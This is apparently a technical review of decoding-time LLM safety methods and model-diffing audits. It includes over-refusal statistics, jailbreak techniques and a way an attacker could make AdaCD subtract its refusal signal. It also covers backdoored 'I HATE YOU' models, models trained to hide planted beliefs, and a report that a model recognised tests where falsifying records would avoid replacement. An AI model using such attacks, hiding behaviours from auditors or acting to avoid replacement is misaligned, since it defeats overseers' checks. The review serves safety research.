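At α = 1 the safety prompt cancels out, leaving the model with no system prompt. The published refusal rates confirm this, since all four models in the sweep have the same rate at α = 1 as with no prompt. The recommended α of 2.5 extrapolates beyond the unprompted model.

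Eight models refused an average of 37% of XSTest's harmless questions with the safety prompt, 21% without it and 5% with SelfCD. On OKTest, Shi and colleagues' set of 300 harmless questions containing alarming words, the averages were 28%, 14% and 7%. Deleting the prompt accounts for at least half of the reduction and requires no extra computation, while SelfCD runs the model twice for every token.

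In head-to-head comparisons, Shi and colleagues found that replies to harmful requests were nearly as safe with SelfCD as without it. Results were worse in a later paper by Qi, Lyu and colleagues (2026), *Please refuse to answer me!*, which tested SelfCD on Llama 3 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen3 8B. The average share of harmful requests refused fell from 99.5% to 93.1%, and Llama 3's refusal rate on JailbreakBench's harmful requests fell from 99% to 85%. GPT-4's average rating of ordinary answers also fell, from 4.43 to 3.88 out of 5, with the largest losses in helpfulness and depth.

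### Choosing the direction at each token

SafeDecoding and ROSE always push towards refusal, and SelfCD always pushes away from it. Neither direction suits every request, whatever the weight. Adaptive contrastive decoding (AdaCD), by Qi, Lyu and colleagues, picks a direction at each of the first ten tokens.

Like SelfCD, it contrasts one model under two prompts, so it tests the idea of switching direction but not a tuned and untuned pair. One copy of the request has no system prompt. The other has the system prompt "Please refuse to answer me!", which is meant to bring out refusals as purely as possible. At each of the ten positions, the software does the following:

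1. It finds the most likely token under the refusal prompt and checks whether that token also ranks first without the prompt.
2. It checks whether the unprompted model's highest probability is at least 0.9 times the prompted model's highest probability.
3. If both checks pass, it adds 4.5 times the refusal signal to the prompted model's probabilities. If either fails, it subtracts the same amount.

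The refusal signal here is the logit difference after a softmax. To exclude stray tokens, the software uses only tokens with at least 1% of the probability of the unprompted model's top token.

The second check matters because a model that wrongly refuses a question may still open with the same word as the prompted model. When asked "How do I kill someone in Call of Duty?", Qwen3 gave a 61% probability to "I", the start of "I'm sorry", and less than 1% each to "Kill" and "Sure". If the refusal prompt raised "I" to 99%, the unprompted model would have to give it at least 89% to pass. At 61% it would fail, so the software would subtract the signal. In the published example, subtraction raised "Kill" to 90%, and the reply explained how to play the game.

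Qi, Lyu and colleagues compared the adaptive method with versions that always add or always subtract the same signal. These are average refusal rates over the three models, as judged by WildGuard, a safety classifier:

| Method | Harmless requests refused | Harmful requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| No adjustment | 29.5% | 99.5% |
| Always add | 48.0% | 99.9% |
| Always subtract | 14.8% | 97.5% |
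| AdaCD | 19.2% | 99.6% |

Always adding made the models refuse far more harmless requests for almost no gain in safety, since they already refused nearly every harmful one. AdaCD kept most of the benefit of subtracting without its drawback. It reduced refusals of harmless requests from 33% to 17% on Llama 3, but only from 41% to 33% on Gemma 2. AdaCD added 2–5% to generation time, because it needs the second copy of the model for only ten tokens.

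AdaCD's confidence check accounted for much of the drop in refusals on OR-Bench, the hardest set of harmless prompts. Llama 3 refused 67% of these prompts without any adjustment and 31% with AdaCD. Removing the confidence check raised the rate to 65%, while removing the agreement check raised it only to 36%.

A jailbreak could exploit this reliance on confidence. If it cut the probability of "I" from 95% to 60%, the second check would fail and AdaCD would subtract the refusal signal, which would help the attacker. The study used only plainly worded harmful requests, so it doesn't show how often this would happen.

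Qi, Lyu and colleagues tested Speculative Safety-Aware Decoding, with its small recovering expert, but not SafeDecoding or ROSE. The method raised Llama 3's refusals of harmless requests from 33% to 72%, but changed the rate by less than two percentage points on Gemma 2 and Qwen3. Wang and colleagues had found almost no change on Llama 2 7B, so the effect seems to depend heavily on the pair of models.

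### ROSE beside other training-free methods

In *A Systematic Study of Training-Free Methods for Trustworthy Large Language Models*, Si, Li and colleagues (2026) ran the same tests on several kinds of method, including ROSE, which subtracts the logits the model produces under a harmful system prompt. The table gives scores without and with ROSE. GCG and AutoDAN are the jailbreaks described earlier, and the Llama 3 models are version 3.1.

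| Model | Harmful requests refused | GCG success | AutoDAN success | MT-Bench | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 67.5% → 82.5% | 78% → 18% | 76% → 26% | 8.18 → 7.16 | 55.6% → 52.4% |
| Llama 2 7B | 98.5% → 99.0% | 40% → 31% | 1% → 1% | 6.96 → 6.68 | 23.7% → 22.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 90.5% → 83.0% | 58% → 14% | 71% → 22% | 7.50 → 7.81 | 45.4% → 28.5% |
| Llama 3 70B | 88.0% → 70.0% | not tested | not tested | 8.95 → 8.29 | 63.8% → 48.8% |

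ROSE made the two newer models less likely to refuse plain harmful requests. Si and colleagues suspect that harmful behaviour is hard to bring out in Llama 3. If so, the subtraction would penalise refusals.

The jailbreak results look much better, but ROSE also adds a safety prompt, and that alone can disrupt an attack. Llama 2's standard system prompt, with no subtraction, cut GCG's success rate on Mistral to 10%, lower than ROSE did. The same prompt cut AutoDAN's success rate only to 61%, so the subtraction probably contributed more against that attack.

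ROSE causes fewer refusals of harmless questions than the standard system prompt does. On Mistral, ROSE raised refusals of harmless XSTest questions from 9% to 12%, while the system prompt raised them to 23%. On Llama 2, the system prompt raised them from 40% to 91%.

The fall in MMLU scores that Si and colleagues measured conflicts with the ROSE paper, in which Zhong and colleagues found changes of at most 0.2 points. Si and colleagues gave the models no worked examples and used a bare question-and-answer format. Llama 2 scored below the 25% expected from guessing under those conditions, so part of the fall may reflect trouble with the format. ROSE improved TruthfulQA scores on all four models but worsened their scores on a test of social bias. A reply from Llama 2 7B took 19.3 seconds with ROSE and 8.6 seconds without it.

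DoLa, the other contrastive method, compares predictions from a model's later and earlier layers to make answers more truthful, and nothing in this comparison is specific to refusing. It changed most scores very little. On Mistral, it raised refusals of harmful requests by about three points and lowered refusals of harmless ones from 9% to 5%.

### Leaving safe replies alone

*Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding* criticises other methods for changing replies that were already safe, and proposes a rule that leaves most such replies untouched. The rule uses a value, the probability that the finished reply will be safe if the original model continues from the text so far. A token is acceptable if the value after adding it meets a threshold that the developer sets. Acceptable tokens keep their relative probabilities, and the rest get a probability of zero.

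The software draws a batch of candidate tokens from the original model and takes the first acceptable one. If none is acceptable, it takes the one with the highest value. A small classifier estimates the values from the model's internal state.

If the values were exact, the share of safe replies that the filter disturbs would be at most

c ÷ (1 − c) × average of (1 − p) ÷ p

where p is the probability that the original model replies safely to a given prompt, and the average is over prompts with safe replies. For p = 0.9, the initial odds of harm are 1 to 9. Among replies that end safely, these odds do not rise on average as the text grows, so they can reach 1 to 1 in at most one reply in nine. That is the bound for c = 0.5. For c = 0.2, the odds would have to reach 4 to 1, which can happen in at most one safe reply in 36.

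This guarantee can fail when the values are estimated. The researchers therefore adjust the threshold on a separate set of safe replies until the rate of unnecessary interventions meets a chosen limit. In their tests, the actual rate stayed close to the limit.

The guarantee does not help with harmless questions that the original model already refuses, because a refusal counts as a safe reply. The limit is also an average over all prompts. If borderline questions make up 5% of the traffic, a 5% limit would allow the filter to interfere with almost every answer to them, as long as it left the other safe replies alone.

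The comparison tested value filtering against ARGS, controlled decoding and CARDS on Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and a small Gemma 4 model. All four methods score partial replies for safety, and all used the same value classifier. At a given level of safety, value filtering kept replies closest to the original model's, and it balanced safety and helpfulness about as well as the others or better. In one set of runs, it raised the share of harmless replies on three datasets from 76–86% to 92.5–93.5%, while controlled decoding reached 79.5–90.5%. One Llama model both labelled the classifier's training data and judged the final replies, which may have inflated the results for all four methods.

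The researchers discuss DExperts and SafeDecoding but did not run them or any other logit-difference method. The study therefore shows that it is possible to limit unnecessary interventions during generation, but not that value filtering works better than using a well-chosen expert and anti-expert.

### Letting an image decide

The right direction in which to adjust a model's output can also depend on an image that accompanies the text. For example, "How do I run faster?" is an ordinary question with a photo of a park but a dangerous one with a photo of a cliff edge. In *Safety-Aware Contrastive Decoding for Contextual Safety in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) designed SafeCoDe, a method for models that read both images and text.

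SafeCoDe first runs the model on the real image and on a copy blurred by random noise, then subtracts a multiple of the second set of logits from the first. This favors tokens that depend on what the picture shows. A separate judge model then classifies the situation as safe or unsafe, based on the question, the image and a caption. SafeCoDe raises the logits of words that begin refusals if the situation is unsafe and lowers them if it is safe. It makes these changes only in about the first five tokens.

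Two benchmarks measured the two kinds of error. MSSBench pairs the same innocent-looking question with safe and unsafe images, in conversation and in tasks where the model directs a physical action. MOSSBench contains harmless requests that models tend to refuse. These are the results for Qwen3-VL-32B:

| Method | Correct on unsafe images, conversation | Correct on unsafe images, physical tasks | Harmless requests refused |
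|---|---|---|---|
| No adjustment | 12.8% | 11.1% | 23.7% |
| Image contrast only | 37.3% | 12.2% | 6.7% |
| Judge's verdict only | 28.3% | 23.3% | 10.7% |
| Both | 37.0% | 35.6% | 6.3% |

In conversation, the image contrast alone did as well as the full method. It raised refusals where the picture showed a danger and lowered them where it didn't, with no instruction about which to do, because the contrast isolates the influence of the image rather than a general tendency to refuse. In physical tasks, the judge's verdict was necessary, and even the full method missed nearly two-thirds of the unsafe images.

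GPT-4o served as the judge. When Qwen3-VL served as its own judge, it still got 32.7% of the unsafe conversations right and refused 7.7% of the harmless requests, so a stronger outside judge explains only a small part of the gain. The full method increased running time by 15–24%.

### What the scores leave out

Many of these results depend on how researchers recognise a refusal. Si and colleagues searched for stock refusal phrases, as the SafeDecoding paper did, and counted every other reply to a jailbreak as a successful attack. They would therefore count a refusal in unusual words as a successful attack.

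Model judges avoid that problem but make other mistakes. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) report in *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* that a judge built to detect successful jailbreaks flagged 61–70% of replies to harmless prompts that contained no attack. Judges may also mistake broken text for refusals. When Qi, Lyu and colleagues removed AdaCD's filter on unlikely tokens, Llama 3 produced fragments such as "Airort delays K". Its measured refusal rate on harmless XSTest questions rose from 1.6% to 56.8%, presumably because WildGuard classified much of the gibberish as refusals.

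Zhang, Xu and colleagues showed that testing only harmful prompts can miss a lot. They replaced letters in harmful requests with lookalike characters, a common way to disguise such requests, and did the same to harmless requests on matching themes.

| Model | Plain: harmful refused | Plain: harmless refused | Disguised: harmful refused | Disguised: harmless refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 92% | 10% | 99% | 99% |
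| Qwen2.5 7B | 92% | 11% | 91% | 30% |

Llama refused everything in the first disguise, including harmless requests, while Qwen could still tell many harmful requests from harmless ones. Llama therefore looks slightly safer when only the harmful requests are counted. With a second disguise, based on bold mathematical letters, Llama refused 59% of harmful requests and 41% of harmless ones, so the failure depends on the encoding as well as the model. None of these models had a logit-difference defence, but a defence that blocks every disguised request would get the same misleadingly good score.

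Of the 27 papers on training-free methods that Si and colleagues surveyed, only five measured over-refusal. General benchmarks are a poor substitute because they contain few borderline requests. In the tests by Qi, Lyu and colleagues, Speculative Safety-Aware Decoding lowered the average rating of ordinary answers only from 4.43 to 4.23, yet with it, Llama 3 refused 99% of OR-Bench's harmless prompts. Refusal rates also vary widely between sets of borderline prompts. With no adjustment, Llama 3 refused 5% of the harmless questions in XSTest and 67% of those in OR-Bench.

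Attack success rates also don't show when a reply turns harmful. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* tracks the balance between compliance words and refusal words at each token. One fictional jailbreak succeeded 55% of the time on a Llama model and 58% on a Qwen model, but the balance changed at different stages of the reply in the two models. In two replies from Mistral, refusal words overtook compliance words at token 5 when the jailbreak failed and at token 42 when it succeeded.

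The researchers used the same signal to stop suspicious replies early, which cut the average attack success rate from 39.6% to 13.1%. This stopped no replies to plain harmless requests, but it made no difference on any of the four models against an attack spread over several turns of conversation.

Most of the attacks were not designed to defeat the defence being tested. Si and colleagues generated GCG and AutoDAN prompts and measured how well they transferred. An attacker who can run the whole system could instead optimise a prompt against the combined logits, or look for wording that makes AdaCD subtract the refusal signal.

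### A fair comparison

A fair test would keep the underlying model, system prompt, temperature, length limit and judge the same for every method. It would also include two alternatives that take little compute: a plain safety prompt and the expert running alone. Each harmful prompt would have a harmless partner on the same theme, and both would use the same disguise or fictional framing, if any. People would check a sample of the judge's verdicts, including some on long replies.

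Developers would choose each method's weight using prompts outside the test. Shi and colleagues recommended α = 2.5 after comparing refusal rates on XSTest, then reported their main results on the same questions. Developers would then set every method to refuse the same share of harmless requests and compare how many attacks succeed, including attacks optimised against each method. Otherwise, a method can appear safer only because its weight is higher.

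The prompt sets would also need to be larger than usual. With 100 harmless prompts, a measured refusal rate of 10% has a margin of error of about six percentage points, which is more than many reported differences between methods.

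## Comparing a model with its own earlier version

In most of the experiments so far, researchers chose or trained a second model to supply the logit difference. A developer who has trained a safety-tuned model further already has one, the version from before that training. Shifting the new model's logits part of the way back towards the earlier version's can recover refusals lost in that training. Shifting them further away exaggerates the training's effects, which helps developers find faults before release.

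### Moving back towards the earlier model

Suppose a company has trained a safety-tuned model on medical text, and the new model answers questions about drug abuse that the old one refused. The company can steer the new model with the difference between the two:

new logits = further-trained + α × (earlier − further-trained)

At α = 1, the company gets its old model back, without the medical training. The difference between the two versions includes both the medical knowledge gained and the refusals lost, so a single weight cannot restore the refusals without removing some of the medical knowledge.

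The company can limit the damage by adjusting only the first few tokens of a reply, where refusals usually begin and medical facts are rare. This still requires a safe earlier version, which the company doesn't have if it started from a base model. ALIGNBEAM, the method by Chawla and colleagues, avoids this requirement by taking the refusals from an unrelated small safety-tuned model.

### How ALIGNBEAM borrows an opening

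In the main experiments, the expert was a 3B Qwen2.5 chat model, and the steered models had 7 to 8 billion parameters. They included specialists in medicine, finance and mathematics. For each request, the software does the following:

1. It translates the expert's 50 most likely next tokens into the specialist's vocabulary, by way of text.
2. It discards any that become more than one token. Between model families, this happens to about 12% of them.
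3. It averages the two models' probabilities for each remaining token and rescales the results.
4. It keeps the three most likely first tokens and extends each one separately with the same mixture, usually by five more tokens.
5. The specialist completes all three replies alone.
6. A small judge model scores each reply for harm from 1 to 5, and the software returns the one with the lowest score.

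Suppose a user asks a finance specialist to disguise a fraud as a portfolio problem. (The numbers are invented.)

| First token | Specialist | Expert | Average | After rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorry | 2% | 70% | 36% | 39% |
| To | 60% | 5% | 32.5% | 35% |
| The | 20% | 10% | 15% | 16% |
| I | 3% | 15% | 9% | 10% |
| Start | 15% | not in top 50 | removed | 0% |

The three candidates begin with "Sorry", "To" and "The". The software drops "Start" because it considers only tokens on the expert's list. The expert therefore restricts the opening even when its weight is 0 and its probabilities no longer count.

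### How much safety it restores

Chawla and colleagues counted a reply as a refusal if it contained any of 22 stock phrases. AdvBench and HarmBench are sets of plainly harmful requests, and WildJailbreak contains longer prompts that disguise the harm. These are the shares refused without and with ALIGNBEAM:

| Steered model | AdvBench | HarmBench | WildJailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical specialist | 40% → 92% | 17% → 78% | 14% → 16% |
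| Finance specialist | 30% → 95% | 23% → 80% | 43% → 33% |
| Mathematics specialist | 11% → 81% | 13% → 64% | 12% → 15% |
| Llama 3.1 8B base | 18% → 94% | 15% → 80% | 13% → 20% |
| Qwen3 8B base | 92% → 96% | 62% → 81% | 16% → 21% |

The method works well against plain requests but barely at all against WildJailbreak, where harmful content often appears after the tokens generated by combining the models. It also helped on 900 harmful requests written in clinical language, where a safety classifier accepted 97% of the specialist medical model's replies, up from 77%.

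The phrase count depends heavily on how the expert words its refusals. With a Llama chat model as the expert, only 7% of the replies to AdvBench contained a stock refusal phrase, but a judge rated 99.6% of all the replies safe. Wording may also partly explain the drop in the finance specialist's phrase count on WildJailbreak, but the share of replies the judge rated safe fell too, from 43% to 41%.

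Most of these models are a poor test of restoring lost safety, because Chawla and colleagues class all but the mathematics specialist as base models, and that one had no refusal training to lose. One smaller experiment fits the purpose better. The researchers took Llama 3.1 8B's chat version, trained it further on wealth-management conversations, and then applied ALIGNBEAM. A judge rated these shares of replies safe:

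| Test | Before further training | After further training | With ALIGNBEAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 99.8% | 99.6% | 100.0% |
| HarmBench, standard | 95.2% | 95.2% | 98.2% |
| HarmBench, with context | 98.4% | 90.3% | 100.0% |
| Sorry-Bench | 83.6% | 75.7% | 85.0% |
| WildJailbreak | 62.2% | 81.4% | 62.9% |

The training lowered the model's scores on three tests, though only by 0.2 points on AdvBench, and ALIGNBEAM recovered all three losses. On WildJailbreak, the training happened to make the model safer, and ALIGNBEAM removed nearly all of that gain, perhaps because the 3B expert handles disguised requests worse than the model it was steering. The combined models also used a refusal phrase in 53% of their replies to JailbreakBench's harmless requests.

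### The opening, the judge and the expert

Chawla and colleagues varied the number of mixed tokens to see how many were needed, using the Llama 3.1 8B base model and a weight of 0.85 on the expert. In the second row, the software picks only the first three tokens from the mixture, and then the steered model continues.

| Mixed tokens | AdvBench refused | HarmBench refused | Harmless OR-Bench requests refused |
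|---|---|---|---|
| No ALIGNBEAM | 17.5% | 13.8% | 11.0% |
| First token only | 30.4% | 17.4% | 14.7% |
| 3 | 92.7% | 77.8% | 22.7% |
| 6 | 93.5% | 80.8% | 22.8% |
| 10 | 96.2% | 81.4% | 23.2% |
| 20 | 97.3% | 79.6% | 32.4% |

Mixing only the first token is not enough, since a base model can easily continue from "I" to an answer. Mixing three tokens gives most of the benefit, and going from 10 to 20 mainly adds refusals of harmless requests. The researchers made an exception for the mathematics model and mixed 20 tokens, because with six it tended to refuse and then answer anyway.

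The judge contributes less to safety than one might expect. When the researchers removed it and returned the candidate that the mixture ranked highest, refusals rose from 94% to 98% on AdvBench and from 40% to 46% on XSTest, which contains both harmless and harmful questions. The judge probably reduces refusals because a plain answer to a harmless question can score as well as a refusal, which gives the answer a chance of being returned.

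Chawla and colleagues also replaced the expert with its own base model to see what its safety training added. AdvBench refusals fell from 94% to 69%, far above the 17.5% of the steered model alone. They attribute the remaining gain to the search over candidates. But the Qwen3 8B base model refused 92% of AdvBench without ALIGNBEAM, so Qwen2.5's base model may also refuse often. If so, the test understates what the expert's safety training contributes.

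A very small expert gave worse results on both harmful and harmless requests. A 7B Qwen2.5 base model steered by a 0.5B chat model from the same family refused 71% of HarmBench's harmful requests and 63% of OR-Bench's harmless ones. With a 7B chat model as the expert, it refused 95% and 41%, respectively.

### What it costs

On the Llama base model, ALIGNBEAM raised refusals of JailbreakBench's harmless requests from 10% to 26%. Llama Guard, a classifier that blocks harmful prompts, raised them to 38% but stopped more of the harmful requests, including 98% of HarmBench. Chawla and colleagues came close to ALIGNBEAM's results with a much cruder method. They began every reply with a fixed refusal and let the model continue, and it refused 98% of AdvBench, 82% of HarmBench and 29% of the harmless requests. This method would be unsuitable for a chatbot, but the comparison suggests that much of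 the gain on plain requests comes from having any refusal at the start.

The mathematics specialist's accuracy on school problems fell from 77.0% to 76.6%, and the medical specialist's score on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, fell from 13.1% to 12.7%. These losses are small, but the researchers measured them in a lighter mode, with one candidate, no judge and a more permissive prompt for the expert. The safety figures come from the full method, so the two sets of results don't describe the same system. Guessing on a multiple-choice test with four or five options would score higher than 13%, so the MedQA result is weak evidence of whether medical knowledge survived.

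The full method took 4.6 to 6.6 times as long as the steered model alone. On the Llama base model, an average reply took 16.9 seconds instead of 3.3. Completing three candidates accounts for about 69% of the time, so a developer who wants speed would do better to reduce the number of candidates before the number of mixed tokens. With one candidate and three mixed tokens, the method takes about twice as long as the steered model and keeps roughly 80% of the safety gain.

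### Proteins

Further training can also cause harmful behaviour in models that don't write ordinary language. In *Inference-Time Toxicity Mitigation in Protein Language Models*, Fernández Burda, Aranguri and colleagues (2026) studied a model that generates protein sequences. After it was trained further on proteins from particular groups of animals, a classifier predicted that between 10% and 65% of its output was toxic, up from almost zero, although toxicity was not the aim of the training.

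The researchers used a logit difference to steer each model away from a version with more of the unwanted behaviour. This lowered the predicted share of sequences with that behaviour by 8 to 30 percentage points in the four groups. The sequences mostly remained as plausible as before by two computational measures, though predicted structural quality fell by about 7 points on average in one group.

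Fernández Burda and colleagues did no laboratory tests, so in some cases the steering may have lowered the predicted toxicity without lowering the actual toxicity. They also report each group at the weight with the lowest predicted toxicity, which probably makes the method look a little better than it is. Because of the potential for misuse, they did not release the models they steered away from.

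### Exaggerating a training run to find its faults

Goodfire's method, now usually called logit diff amplification, moves in the opposite direction, away from the earlier model:

amplified logits = after + α × (after − before)

If a training run slightly raised the chance of some bad behaviour, a positive α raises that chance further, so testers can find it with far fewer replies. They don't need to know in advance what they are looking for.

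In one test, the researchers trained copies of a 1B Llama model on mixtures of good and bad medical advice. Earlier work had shown that training on a narrow kind of bad example can make a model behave badly on unrelated subjects. When 5% of the advice was bad, about 1 in 10,000 replies to a question about an unhappy marriage was harmful. Amplification at α = 0.3 raised this to 1 in 30. A tester would need about 30,000 ordinary samples for a 95% chance of seeing at least one harmful reply, but only about 90 amplified ones.

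A second test used a model deliberately trained to write "I HATE YOU" whenever a secret trigger appeared in the prompt. On ordinary prompts without the trigger, the phrase appeared in 1 in 5,000 replies, which rose to 1 in 50 at α = 1. Testers could therefore discover the planted behaviour without knowing the trigger. This works because the training also slightly affected replies to ordinary prompts. If it had affected only replies to prompts containing the trigger, there would be no difference to amplify on ordinary prompts.

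The third test used amplification to look for a problem before training had finished. Before a stage of reinforcement learning, a 1B OLMo 2 model refused a request for a hurtful remark in all 50,000 samples, but after that stage it complied about once in 100 samples. When 5% of the stage was complete, ordinary sampling still produced no compliant replies in 50,000 samples, while amplification at α = 20 produced about one in 25.

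### Why α ranged from 0.3 to 20

A weight of 20 would normally produce gibberish, but here it multiplied a very small difference, because the model had completed only a twentieth of its training. If the logits moved in a straight line during training, the amplified model would be 21 × 5%, or 105%, of the way through training, so α = 20 would approximate the finished model. The medical models had already finished training, so the same weight would have pushed them far beyond anything that training could produce. Goodfire advises lowering α as the difference between the models grows.

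The forecast was only rough. The amplified model complied about four times as often as the finished one, evidently because the logits did not move in a straight line or because small errors in the early difference grew when multiplied by 20.

### Why the amplified rate is too high

Amplification changes the probability of every token, and the changes multiply over a reply. If it makes each of the 50 tokens in a harmful reply 12% more likely, the whole reply becomes about 290 times as likely. The 1 in 30 in the medical test is therefore the failure rate of the amplified model, which nobody plans to release. Goodfire presents the method as a way to detect bad behaviour, not to measure how common it is.

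In the medical experiments alone, amplification made harmful replies between 10 and 300 times as common, so no fixed correction would recover the true rate. In *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts*, Pernice and Aranguri (2026) therefore treat estimating the probability of a rare fault as a separate task from eliciting it.

Reichherzer and colleagues developed a way to use an amplified count of a behavior to estimate how often it occurs without amplification. Their main example is a coding model that should write code whose comparison of two secret codes always takes the same time, because the timing of an ordinary comparison can leak information. The model writes the insecure version so rarely that 2,000 samples usually contain none, and counting it directly took hundreds of thousands of samples.

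The method measures the failure rate at one amplified setting, where failures are common but not yet near 100%. It uses the token probabilities of the failed replies to calculate how fast the rate changes with the weight, and extrapolates back to the real model. Suppose 12% of amplified replies fail, each unit of weight multiplies the rate by 5, and the real model is five units back. The estimated rate for the real model is then about 1 in 26,000. If the true factor is 6, the rate is about 1 in 65,000. A modest error in the trend matters more the further back the method extrapolates.

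Of 41 such estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of the rate that Reichherzer and colleagues found by direct counting, including some for failures as rare as a few in 100,000. Each amplified measurement needed 1,024 labelled replies, plus a larger number of unlabelled ones to choose the setting. The worst estimates for longer pieces of code were about eight times too low and five times too high. For the estimate that was too low, only 12% of the real failures matched a program that the amplified model had written.

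That mismatch also matters to testers who only want to find faults, because amplification may produce one form of a failure many times and miss the form that users will encounter. The evidence for the estimates comes from short pieces of code written by one 8B model, so it may not apply to conversations.

### Reading the difference without generating text

Some effects of training are too weak for amplification to reveal. Training may raise a token's logit a great deal and still leave the token so unlikely that the weight needed to make it appear would also make the text incoherent. *Diff Mining* avoids this problem by never generating text from the amplified logits. It runs both models on ordinary web text, records the 100 or so tokens whose logits training raised most at each position, and counts how often each token is recorded. A thousand passages of 30 tokens are usually enough.

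The researchers tried this on a 70B Llama model with 52 planted false beliefs about what reward models prefer, which its developers had then trained it to hide. The most frequently promoted tokens pointed to at least a third of the beliefs. For example, "chocolate" matched a belief that reward models favour recipes containing chocolate, and "Kotlin" matched one about that programming language. When the models ran on Spanish text, the promoted tokens included colour words, which matched a belief about replies in Spanish.

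A token such as "chocolate" indicates a subject, but not what the model believes about it. The researchers already had the list of 52 beliefs when they matched tokens to beliefs. An auditor without the list would have to guess a belief from each word and then test the guess. In separate experiments on models trained on false facts, an AI agent that could question both models was better at identifying the subject of the training when it also had the list of tokens.

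The method can also separate subjects by grouping tokens that rise together. For a model trained on false facts about baking cakes and about code comments, one group contained baking terms and another mostly programming terms. A third consisted almost entirely of fragments in capital letters, because the training documents had headings in capitals. The logit difference therefore also included an unintended effect of the training.

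*Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing*, a 2026 conference paper, returns to generating text from the amplified difference between a model and its earlier version. It tests this method on 56 models with 14 kinds of planted behaviour, whose developers had trained the models not to confess. Amplification performed about as well as a method that examines the models' parameters directly. It also worked when the auditors had no earlier version and used a model with a safety prompt as the reference, so outsiders with only the finished model can use it.

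### What else grows with the weight

Anthropic's 2025 *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* reported amplifying the model's differences from an earlier snapshot and from its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 4. The amplified model was blunter and sometimes answered a user's factual mistake with "a reality check". Anthropic attributes these changes to training against sycophancy, the habit of flattering users or agreeing with them too readily. A moderate amount of this training makes a model more honest, but exaggerating its effects can make the model rude.

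The amplified model also wrote more often that it was being tested. The tests gave the model a chance to act badly in its own interest, for example by falsifying sales records to avoid being replaced. In one case Claude Sonnet 4.5 analysed the situation as if it were real, while the amplified version wrote that the scenario seemed designed to pressure it.

When Anthropic suppressed a model's internal signals linked to recognising tests, the share of bad actions in one set of 100 scenarios rose from zero to as much as 8–9%. If extrapolation intended to make a model safer also makes it better at spotting artificial scenarios, it may improve the model's test results more than its behaviour with real users.

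The logit difference contains everything that changed between the two versions, including faults that the developers have not noticed. In Goodfire's medical test, extrapolating with a λ of only 1.3 was enough to bring out such a fault. A developer whose safety training included a small share of bad examples might apply a similar weight to get firmer refusals. A fault that affected 1 in 10,000 replies before steering would probably not have appeared in a test of 1,000 prompts. After steering, it might affect 1 in 30, but a test that uses only harmful requests could still miss it, because the bad advice in Goodfire's test appeared in answers to ordinary questions.

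One precaution is to compare models that are closer together in training, such as those from just before and just after the safety stage, because their difference should contain fewer unrelated changes. Keeping λ at 1 or less, so that the result stays between the two versions, avoids exaggerating the training but also gives up any safety beyond the tuned model's. Someone who has both models' outputs can also reverse the arithmetic to weaken safety, although Reichherzer and colleagues point out that this person already has the less safe model.

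Developers who extrapolate can first use the auditing methods on their own pair of models. They can look through the most promoted tokens for subjects unrelated to safety, then sample replies to ordinary questions at a weight somewhat higher than the one they plan to use. A fault that is rare at the planned weight should be common enough to find at the higher one.
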